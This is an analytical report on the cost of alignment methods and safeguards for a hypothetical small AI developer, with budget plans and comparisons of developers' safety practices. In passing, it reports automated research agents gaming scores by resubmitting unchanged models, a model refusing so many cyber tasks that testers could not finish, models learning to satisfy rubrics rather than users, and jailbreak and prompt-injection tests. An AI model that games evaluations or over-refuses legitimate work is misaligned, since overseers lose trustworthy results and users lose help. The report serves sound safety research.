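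Almost anyone can afford the fine-tuning stage. The invented company would spend about $90 to write and judge 10,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each (including the policy). Training on them takes a few GPU-hours. As with classifiers, the main expense is the two weeks an employee spends writing the rules.

Academic groups have reproduced the idea on small models. In 2025, the STAR-1 project fine-tuned open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned over safety policies. It left out reinforcement learning, the expensive part. The project reported that safety improved by about 40% on average across four benchmarks, while performance on reasoning tests fell by about 1%. Benchmarks of harmful requests don't measure how well a model resists attackers who adapt to it, so these results don't prove that the small models are as robust as OpenAI's.

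Deliberative alignment also costs money to run, because the user or the developer pays for the extra reasoning. If the assistant writes 300 more tokens per 1,000-token exchange, the cost rises by about 30%, more than Anthropic's first classifiers added. A model that already reasons at length may need few extra tokens. For an ordinary assistant, a probe is much cheaper to run.

### When users can download the weights

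None of these safeguards applies to someone who has downloaded the model. Classifiers and probes run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. Nobody monitors the downloaded model's conversations, and the developer can't recall copies after release.

Training the model to refuse offers limited protection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps.

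If the invented company keeps its finished model on its own servers, classifiers protect against misuse by its customers. They don't prevent misuse of the base model, which the public could already download. If the company publishes its own weights, it has to rely on what information the model does and doesn't contain.

### Filtering dangerous material from pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training text. Their filter first checks every document for suspicious terms, which ordinary processors can do quickly. In the full version, it then runs a small classifier on the documents that contain such terms to select which to remove. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared them.

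On a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, the unfiltered model answered 43% correctly and the filtered models 34% to 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Average scores on general tests hardly changed. More importantly, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information found in a prompt or through a search tool, so the team recommends combining it with other defences.

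The team calculated that the full filter added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed to train a model. It added proportionally more chip time, 18%, probably because much of its work doesn't suit AI chips. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. At $2 per GPU-hour, filtering would cost about $5,800, and a developer can use the filtered text for any number of models.

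Training from scratch is the expensive part of filtering. One of these small models would cost about $31,000 in compute, and the team did all its pretraining under a $476,000 contract. A competitive model such as Olmo 3 costs far more. Non-profit groups such as Ai2 and mid-sized companies such as MiniMax can afford to filter because they pay for pretraining anyway. Developers also need labelled examples of what to remove. O'Brien's team could use about 24,000 biology papers that experts had already collected, but a developer worried about another subject might have to pay specialists to find examples.

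The invented company uses a base model that somebody else has already trained, so it would have to find one whose developer filtered the training data. O'Brien and colleagues released models like this, but did not train them to compete with the best models of their size, so the company would have to accept a much weaker assistant if it used one.

Filtering can remove knowledge of a narrow subject, but it doesn't suit problems such as flattery or dishonesty, which don't depend on a set of documents that a developer could find and delete.

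### What sparse autoencoders do

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Examining individual neurons isn't enough, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

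A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these concepts again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two steps:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model. The first step turns it into a much longer list, f, whose entries are called features. The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few remain active. The second step tries to rebuild the original activations from those few. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts to make this quantity small:

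‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. The setting λ determines their relative weight. If training succeeds, a feature may be active mainly on text about one recognisable thing, such as online scams. Researchers can then check whether the feature is active when the model deceives a user, or alter it and see how the model's answer changes.

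### Making interpretability tools and using them

A university group can afford to train a single sparse autoencoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports training one on a language model in about 24 hours on one A100 chip, which would cost about $48 at $2 an hour. But one autoencoder covers only one point in the model, and a concept may form over many layers.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a set of more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of two small models and parts of a larger one. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. GPT-3 required about 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule, so a fifth of that would take about 44,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $88,000. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B,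 one of the models covered.

Storage could cost an outsider more than compute. Lieberum's team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22,500 terabytes), which would cost $450,000 a month to keep in cloud storage at $20 per terabyte a month. The team found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than producing them again, but producing them again might be cheaper for a developer that rents everything. The activations for a single point in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, which would cost $2,200 a month to store at the same rate, while running the text through the model again would take about 100 GPU-hours, or $200.

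Google DeepMind's newer release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), is even larger and covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. At $20 per terabyte, storage alone would cost $2.2 million a month, which would use up the invented company's yearly budget in less than five months.

Using the finished tools costs very little. Anyone can download them or try them in a free online demonstration, and some work with the chat versions of Gemma 3. But an autoencoder works only on the model it was trained for, and it may work less well after a developer fine-tunes that model. The invented company could use Google's tools if it had started from Gemma 3 27B, but for its own 32-billion-parameter model it would have to train autoencoders at a few chosen points in the model.

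A small developer would also need someone who could interpret the results. Lieberum and colleagues call sparse autoencoders an immature technique, and researchers disagree about how to measure their quality. A company of 30 people would probably get more from a simple probe that detects one known problem than from a complete map of its model. Interpretability research may eventually uncover faults that behavioural tests miss, but a small developer can leave most of it to others for now.

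### Audits by another model

An alignment audit tests a model for bad behaviour in realistic, open-ended situations. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of the work. The developer describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model simulates the user and any tools over several turns. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery.

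Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 such descriptions when it released Petri in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored as the safest overall. In the audits, some models also reported supposed wrongdoing even when the act was plainly harmless, which a fixed list of test questions would probably have missed.

Running such an audit is cheap. Suppose the company tests 100 situations ten times each, and in each run the auditor and judge together read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000. With a closed model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the 1,000 runs cost $1,200. Having an employee spend ten minutes on each of the 50 worst transcripts adds about $1,300. Running the company's own assistant adds little, at $0.89 per million tokens.

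The results depend on the auditor as well as the judge. A weak auditor may write scenarios so artificial that the assistant behaves unusually well. Petri is a good way for a small developer to find out what to investigate, but it can't certify that a model is safe.

### Automated alignment researchers

Someone has to work out how to fix the faults that audits find. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents did much of this work (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small open-weight models and shared the results. Each attempt could use one H200 chip for about 30 minutes. The agents could not train the model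 on the outputs of Claude or any larger model, and the team rejected methods that clearly damaged general skills.

The agents found useful methods for all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times the size, and mostly improved behaviour in Petri audits. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with an average of 20% for methods proposed by experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to improve it, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

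An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and five chips at $2 an hour each would add $480, for a total of about $1,400 per problem, not counting the chips used for testing. One person working for eight hours would earn $1,200.

Chen's team also ran 12 agents for a week on all ten problems together, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the one to be aligned, the same size as the invented company's. The agents would cost about $8,000, and the chips would add $8,000 to $32,000 if each agent needed between two and eight. The total of $16,000 to $40,000 is less than half a per cent of the company's budget. Anthropic has published the software so that others can align their own models.

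The agents mostly trained models on data those models had generated themselves, so a small developer wouldn't need a stronger teacher or much human data. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only part of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent optimised for the same ten problems that the test measured, so this result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

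Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an earlier trial in which agents worked for 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, on a different problem, how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The agents did far better than two human researchers on small models, but their best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The company should therefore test any method on its own model, even if it worked well on a smaller one.

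Chen and colleagues found that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. These cases were fairly easy to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats honest mistakes as the greater concern, because agents may produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer confident in a model that isn't safe. This danger is greatest where nobody has a reliable test. A small developer can reasonably use such agents to reduce a fault it can measure, but would need an experienced researcher to check their work on faults that are harder to measure.

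### Sorting the methods by who can afford them

The table sorts the methods by how the invented company could get them. "Outside help" means hired specialists or work that another organisation has already paid for.

| Method | What drives the cost | Cost to the company | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free classifier or probe | Traffic | About 1–5% of running costs | Most developers |
| Reasoning over a written policy | Staff time, then traffic | About $13,000, plus longer answers | Most developers |
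| Petri audit | Number of situations | About $2,500 | Most developers |
| Automated researchers | Model size, number of attempts | $16,000–40,000 | Most companies, if they have good tests |
| Review of flagged messages | Traffic and false alarms | $4,000–30,000 a month | Smaller developers with outside help |
| Expert attacks on a classifier | Rare staff | $153,000–230,000 | Smaller developers with outside help |
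| Published interpretability tools | Skilled staff | Mostly salaries | Smaller developers with outside help |
| Filtered pretraining data | Training from scratch | Over $2 million with the base model | Developers that pretrain; others need a filtered base model |
| Interpretability tools for a whole model family | Model size, storage, rare staff | Millions of dollars | The largest developers |
| Alignment research on unreleased leading models | Access to internal models | Not for sale | The largest developers |

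As with teacher models, most of the cheap methods exist because a large company paid to develop them and then published the results. Smaller developers therefore depend on what the largest companies choose to release and which models those releases work with.

This makes the choice of base model partly a safety decision. A slightly weaker model with published interpretability tools, a compatible safety classifier or filtered training data could save the company work it lacks the money and staff to do. The company should compare base models on these advantages before it pays for any post-training.

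## What three budgets buy

After choosing a base model, the invented company has to decide how much of its $10 million yearly budget to spend on turning the model into an assistant. Spending $20,000 would use 0.2% of that budget, $500,000 would use 5%, and $10 million would use all of it.

Salaries matter most at the low end. Fortune (2026), citing the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, reports that the median base salary offered to software engineers at venture-backed start-ups is $200,000, 25% more than in 2022. Fast AI Jobs' *Machine Learning Engineer Salary at AI Startups (2026)* (2026) gives a median of $209,750 for machine-learning engineers, though from only 62 advertised salaries. If taxes, benefits and equipment add 30%, a machine-learning engineer on that median salary costs about $273,000 a year. The company's average of $333,000 per employee is therefore about right for someone with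 more experience than the median. At $333,000 a year, three weeks of one engineer's time costs $19,200, nearly all of the smallest plan's budget.

Waiting to hire is unlikely to make engineers cheaper. According to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*, the median salary for AI and machine-learning engineers rose 9.1% between January 2024 and February 2026, and their median initial share grant rose 31%. A company short of cash can pay partly in shares, but its competitors can offer shares too.

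### Free data and recipes

The company can get some of the human preference data it needs for free. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 human comparisons that Nvidia has released under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use as long as the user credits the source. Three to five people judged each pair independently, so at $5 per judgement the same work would cost roughly $600,000 to $1 million.

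Human data is much more attractive to a small developer than its market price suggests. Banerjee and colleagues found that $13,000 worth of HelpSteer3 comparisons beat AI feedback for two of the three models they tested, and a developer can download those comparisons for free.

Other datasets have less convenient terms. Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of UltraFeedback and Nectar, two popular sets with labels from GPT-4. The Reddit comparisons that made Banerjee's models worse have no formal licence. Banerjee's team plans to release its own AI comparisons for non-commercial use only, because it wrote the prompts using a collection with the same restriction. The company would have to generate its own comparisons.

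Published recipes, such as Ai2's for Olmo 3, save even more than published data. Banerjee and colleagues published their code and settings for LoRA, including two passes through the data and a DPO learning rate one-tenth of that for supervised fine-tuning. They chose these settings for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the company should still try a few learning rates on its larger model.

### Paying for training by the token

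A company without staff to manage chips can rent the whole training process. The customer supplies the data and the training program, and the provider runs the hardware and charges for each token. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* gives the rates for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. For Qwen3.8-27B, the listed model closest to the company's in size and design, a million tokens cost $4.10 to train on, $5.60 to generate and $0.70 to read as input. Fireworks, a competitor, charges the same for training and generation but $1.86 for input.

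DPO on 100,000 pairs, or 200 million tokens, would cost about $820 on Tinker, plus $140 to $820 for the reference model, depending on which rate applies. On rented chips, the same run would cost between $72 and $1,550. The short-answer GRPO run would cost about $15,500 on Tinker to write the answers and train on them, excluding any reward or reference model, compared with $2,000 to $32,000 on rented chips. Tinker isn't necessarily cheaper, but the company knows the price in advance and doesn't pay for idle chips. It also saves an engineer from setting up servers, which would cost $6,400 if it took a week, several times the price of the DPO run.

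Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that renting chips becomes cheaper than using Tinker once the chips are busy 40% to 50% of the time. His employer rents out chips, so he has an interest in the answer, but his reasoning is sound. He also notes that Tinker offers only LoRA and that its prices for generating text rose by about 50% in July 2026. Customers can take their trained weights elsewhere but have to rewrite their training code.

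The choice of models may be the bigger problem. Thinking Machines retired Qwen3-32B in June 2026, along with every Llama model it had offered. Qwen3.8-27B has already been through Alibaba's post-training, so a company that adapts it inherits Alibaba's decisions about behaviour. The few base models on Thinking Machines' list have 35 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest uses only 3 billion for each token. The company could ask for its own base model but can't count on getting it.

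Training prices don't cover running the finished model. Together AI, another such service, bills hosting by the minute until the customer stops it. Fireworks charges $8 an hour for an H100, so running one chip all month costs about $5,800. A developer on the smallest budget should stop the hosting between tests.

### Free computing time from governments

Public schemes can replace much of the chip rental, if the company is in the right place.

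| Scheme | Who qualifies | What it grants | Worth at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Gateway | Researchers at UK universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | $20,000 |
| UK, Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium businesses | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | $40,000 |
| EU, Fast Lane | Small and medium businesses working on AI | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | $100,000 |
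| EU, Large Scale | Developers of larger AI models | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over up to a year | Over $100,000 |
| US, NAIRR | Universities and non-profits, and small businesses with federal grants | 12-month awards of varying size | Varies |

The British figures come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. In *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI promises successful Rapid Access applicants their chips within two weeks and says it can add 50% to an award that is nearly used up. The scheme supports development before a product reaches the market. It gives no money but counts as a subsidy under UK law. A separate pilot, described in *Cloud access call* (2026), offered about 20 smaller companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits, but accepted applications for only a week in July.

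EuroHPC JU promises approval within four working days in *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and describes its larger awards in *AI Factories Access Calls*. Small AI companies get the computing time free, while other industrial users pay (LUMI, *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*). In return, users have to write a report, acknowledge the support in publications and contribute to events (EuroHPC JU, *FAQs*). British companies may also qualify for some of the European machines.

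An American company of this kind would probably get nothing from the NAIRR programme. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists AI safety among the programme's priorities but says start-ups are eligible only if they have federal grants. The programme has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, according to NSF, and is far more useful to a university group.

### What nobody can share

None of these resources gives the company human judgements of its own model's answers. Wang and colleagues collected answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so their annotators never saw the faults of the company's model. The team also removed unsafe requests, so a model trained on the data would learn little about when to refuse.

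Expert judgement is also missing, unless the company works in one of a few fields. Nvidia's specialists covered science and mathematics, programming, and 13 languages. A company that sells to law firms or hospitals would have to find its own lawyers or doctors, because no public scheme provides them. The $20,000 plan includes neither kind of judgement, while much of the money in the two larger plans goes to both.

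All three plans include salaries and use the earlier prices, with chips at $2 an hour and training at the slow pace measured for Olmo 3. They assume the assistant handles a million exchanges a month after release.

### The $20,000 plan

| Item | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | HelpSteer3; 40,000 AI comparisons of the model's own answers; 60,000 teacher answers | $500 |
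| Compute | One supervised fine-tuning run and two DPO runs | $4,400 |
| Red-teaming | 3,000 automated attempts | $100 |
| Evaluation | 250 Petri runs and some short benchmarks | $400 |
| Safeguards | A free classifier, running for a year | $400 |
| Staff | One engineer for two weeks | $12,800 |
| Reserve | About one failed run | $1,400 |

Two weeks is enough only for an engineer who has done this before and follows a published recipe closely. Someone learning on the job might need three months, which would cost $83,000. A university group that pays salaries from other funds could spend the $12,800 on about 2,500 human comparisons instead.

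The engineer should set up the tests first, because without a score for the starting model nobody can tell whether training helped. Supervised fine-tuning comes next, since the model has to write usable answers before a judge can compare them. Judging 40,000 pairs in both orders with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model more than twenty times the size of the company's, costs about $390 at Fireworks' prices. That assumes 2,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens per vote. The engineer then trains one version on HelpSteer3 and another on the AI comparisons and keeps the better one, since mixing the two datasets brought no gain in Banerjee's experiment. Checking the red-teaming results takes about a day.

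If money runs short, the company should drop the HelpSteer3 run, which saves $1,550. The HelpSteer3 comparisons are good, but they contain no harmful requests and no answers from the company's model. Cutting the tests would save a few hundred dollars, but the engineer wouldn't know whether the training had worked.

The judge's bias toward longer answers is the fault most likely to go uncorrected, because no person checks its choices. After DPO, the assistant's answers would get longer without becoming more informative, while the judge's scores kept improving. To check for this before training, the engineer can have the judge label 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, which costs about $10, and compare how often the judge and the human annotators pick the longer answer. If the judge picks it much more often, the engineer can remove some of the training pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer.

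Another free check is to measure the share of answers that stop mid-sentence, though Banerjee and colleagues warn that a steady share doesn't prove that further training is safe.

### The $500,000 plan

With 25 times as much money, the company can pay people to look at its model. It still can't afford the standard vendor contract from Lambert's example, because that would use up the whole budget.

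| Item | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Five rounds of 40,000 AI comparisons; 10,000 usable comparisons by generalists and 2,000 by lawyers | $130,000 |
| Compute | Four fine-tuning runs, 15 DPO runs and one short-answer GRPO run | $60,000 |
| Red-teaming | General and specialist testers, with a second round after fixes; 39,000 automated attempts | $115,000 |
| Evaluation | Two Petri audits; 1,500 blind comparisons by people | $20,000 |
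| Safeguards | A classifier and 25 hours a month of outside review, for a year | $15,000 |
| Staff | Two people for 12 weeks | $154,000 |
| Reserve | Fresh comparisons for checking progress | $6,000 |

The data row is based on the company discarding a fifth of the data it buys. The lawyers' share is about 420 hours, so ten lawyers could finish it in little more than a week each. The company could recruit them itself if vendors turned down such a small order. Planning the red-teaming, checking its results and writing the classifier's rules take about seven of the 24 weeks of staff time.

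The company should spend the money in small steps. It begins with a round of AI feedback, then has generalists label 5,000 of the same pairs, chosen at random, to measure where the judge goes wrong. The other 5,000 human comparisons go to pairs that are hard for the judge. The evidence for this second step is limited. Ding and colleagues note that the main study of such routing tested reward models and the choice of the best of several answers, and left open whether the benefit carries over to DPO. The lawyers should start after that, once the model's simpler faults are gone, because their time costs five times as much. Red-teaming should come after the last DPO run.

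The runs in this plan need about 30,200 GPU-hours. An EU Fast Lane award of free computing time would cover them all, and a free British award with its top-up would cover all but about 200 hours. The saving would pay for nine more weeks of an engineer's time. But the hours expire after three months, and a British award can't be postponed once made. A company that applies before its human data arrives could spend half of that time waiting.

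If the company has no free chips, the GRPO run is the first thing to cut. It accounts for up to $32,000, and the company can add it later without repeating any other step. Without it, the model will probably follow instructions less exactly.

This plan's weak point is that the company collects human data only once for five rounds of training, so the data can go stale. A sign of this is that another round of training on the same comparisons brings no improvement. To check for improvement, the company can pay people $1,000 after each round to make 200 blind comparisons between answers from the old and new versions. With so few comparisons, the new version has to win about 57% of them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A poor learning rate or too much training can also stop progress, but if a small batch of fresh comparisons helps where the old ones don't, the data was stale.

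### The $10 million plan

The company can't spend its entire yearly budget on alignment and still have a product. This plan therefore assumes that investors provide an extra $10 million, which the company spends over a year with four releases.

| Item | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 200,000 usable comparisons by generalists and 20,000 by doctors, in four rounds; 1,000 expert-written tasks with rubrics | $3.4 million |
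| Compute | 20 short-answer GRPO runs, two long-answer runs, one pass through the expert tasks, and DPO | $1.7 million |
| Red-teaming | Testers for four releases; expert attacks on the classifier | $700,000 |
| Evaluation | Repeated agent tests and blind comparisons by people, for each release | $300,000 |
| Safeguards | Review of flagged messages; automated alignment researchers | $400,000 |
| Staff | Ten people for a year | $3.3 million |
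| Reserve | | $200,000 |

This plan improves on the middle one mainly by having people judge the model again before every release, so that their comparisons reflect its current answers. Meta did the same for Llama 2 on a larger scale. A developer on this budget could instead train its own base model from filtered data, but a project like Olmo 3 would cost $2.75 million, which is most of what this plan spends on human data.

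Hiring has to come first. Ten new people would enlarge the company by a third, and if they arrive six months late, the vendor will be delivering data to a team that can't use it. The company should then buy a trial batch of perhaps 5,000 comparisons and train on it before booking the first full round. It should keep the money for later rounds uncommitted, because each round costs about $310,000 for the generalists alone and may add nothing beyond AI feedback. Expert tasks can wait until the model succeeds at a few per cent of them.

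The two long-answer runs are the easiest to cut. They cost $660,000 and mainly improve reasoning, and an open-weight model with similar skills may well be available within a year. An EU Large Scale award might cover part of the compute. The largest British awards, up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, go to scientific projects, so a commercial assistant would be unlikely to qualify.

So much reinforcement learning creates a danger that the smaller plans largely avoid. A model that trains on the same rubrics many times can learn to satisfy the rubrics instead of the person asking. For instance, a medical answer might mention every item on the rubric and still bury the one warning that mattered. Training scores would keep rising, and the company would notice the fault only because doctors comparing the new and old versions blind stopped preferring the new one. The plan pays for 500 specialist comparisons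 per release to catch this, and the doctors who make them shouldn't be the ones who wrote the rubrics.

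## Whether cost explains what smaller developers leave out

The $20,000 plan includes a free classifier, thousands of automated attacks and an audit by another model, yet many developers with far more money publish no evidence of doing as much. If cost were the main reason developers leave out such work, richer developers would do consistently more than poorer ones, nearly everyone would use the cheap methods, and practice would improve as prices fell. Most of the evidence on these points comes from companies much larger than the invented company.

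### Rich companies with poor grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on each company up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, using US letter grades from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

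The table includes the two areas closest to the work priced so far. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testers and bug bounties. Current harms covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and real incidents.

| Company | Overall score | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
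| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F |

Money helps, since the four highest scorers are all very well-funded American companies. But among companies that can afford the work, wealth predicts little about their scores. Anthropic scores twice as high as Meta, which is far richer. Z.ai, which took in $105 million in 2025, has almost the same score as Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest companies. Z.ai also does better than Meta on current harms, although lawsuits over children's safety lowered Meta's grade in that category. xAI has the money to train leading models, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety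 team.

All nine companies share some omissions. For example, none had run a trial of whether its current flagship model helps untrained people do dangerous things. Paying the participants in the 153-person trial described earlier would have cost about $680,000. That could deter a small company but would hardly deter Google.

The index mainly measures what companies disclose. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute can't verify their claims or see work that a company keeps private. Reviewers weigh the indicators within each area as they see fit. Many indicators concern whistleblowing rules, public policy or military contracts, so a low overall score doesn't prove that a company skipped safety training. Even the smallest companies on the list spend many times more than the invented company.

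### Cheap methods, used selectively

A developer that has already run a safety test can publish the result for almost nothing. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them available by launch. The nine developers include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so a lack of money can't be the general explanation for the missing results.

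SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a named model. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis didn't credit a flagship model's result to the other sizes in the same family, and it warned that a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The 3.6% figure therefore understates how many models had some testing. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers.

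Independent tests give a better idea of what developers train their models to do. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

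The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, refusing none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks. The two results are compatible if the model has learned to recognise requests that sound criminal but misses dangerous work that sounds professional.

Z.ai has therefore adopted a cheap method, refusal training, but applied it narrowly. Applying it more widely would probably not cost much. By the earlier estimate, an open-weight teacher model could generate 10,000 example answers for under $5. Even if examples for agents cost a thousand times more, the total would be under $5,000, compared with the $216 million the company spent on research and development compute in four quarters.

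CAISI's comparison with American models is somewhat uneven. The American models had their usual classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without added safeguards, as it would for someone hosting it privately. So part of the gap comes from the classifiers rather than training. The politics are another reason for some caution. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, the commerce secretary presented the work as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

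But Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk, three low and one controllable.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 worked on exploits as readily as GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network.

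The developers themselves disclose little. Z.ai published no results from safeguard tests for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. DeepSeek says it uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, attacks them to find faults, and combines automatic filters with human review. It doesn't link these measures to test results for any particular model, so outsiders can't tell how much effect they have. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* finds that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests.

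Safety can also vary widely within one company. The security vendor F5 tested eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for its *AI Insights May 2026* (2026). The largest scored 92.37 on F5's security scale, and the two smallest (0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters) scored under 2. Alibaba's budget was the same for all eight, and small models cost less to train. Either Alibaba put less safety work into the small models, or small models can't retain as much of it. If the second explanation is right, spending more might not help.

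### Whether practice improves as prices fall

No published survey appears to track which alignment methods smaller developers use from year to year, so nobody can properly test whether cost explains what they leave out. To test it, researchers could ask the same developers each year which methods they had used, such as automated audits or paid outside testers, and compare the answers with the prices those developers faced.

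The safety index is the nearest substitute because most of its indicators stay the same between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported promising signs among the lower-ranked companies and suggested they might close some of the gap. By the following July, Meta's grade had risen, Alibaba's had stayed the same, and Z.ai's, xAI's and DeepSeek's had fallen. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Petri, which made a basic audit possible for a few thousand dollars, and free classifiers were already available.

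Seven months is a short time, though, and the institute had also added a reviewer, along with indicators on incidents and military use that could lower a grade without any change in training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but many of them only use AI, and adopting a policy doesn't show how a developer trains its models. If falling prices have had any effect, it has been too small to show up in such rough measurements.

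### What else could explain the gaps

Customers may not be asking for safety. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese AI models in America to their low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading models. A developer that competes on these qualities has little reason to pay for training its model to refuse harmful requests when customers have not asked for this and could undo it in the downloaded model.

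GLM-5.2's results fit this explanation fairly well. CAISI tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of 31 public attacks ever succeeded. A hijacked agent harms the customer who runs it, whereas a detailed answer about a pathogen mostly endangers other people. GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models on the risk to its own customers. This could be a coincidence, since a model that follows instructions well may also be better at ignoring planted ones.

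Developers may also fear that safety training will make a model less useful. There is some basis for this in security work, where a request to exploit a flaw may come from the person whose job is to fix it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's cyber tasks that the testers couldn't finish the benchmark, and a security team would have had the same trouble. The loss seems small for ordinary skills. STAR-1's safety training, for example, lowered scores on reasoning tests by only about 1%.

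A more recent case is harder to interpret. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data when it built a new model, but the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. Removing the data made the model little worse for Moonshot's customers, but it may not have made it much less useful to an attacker.

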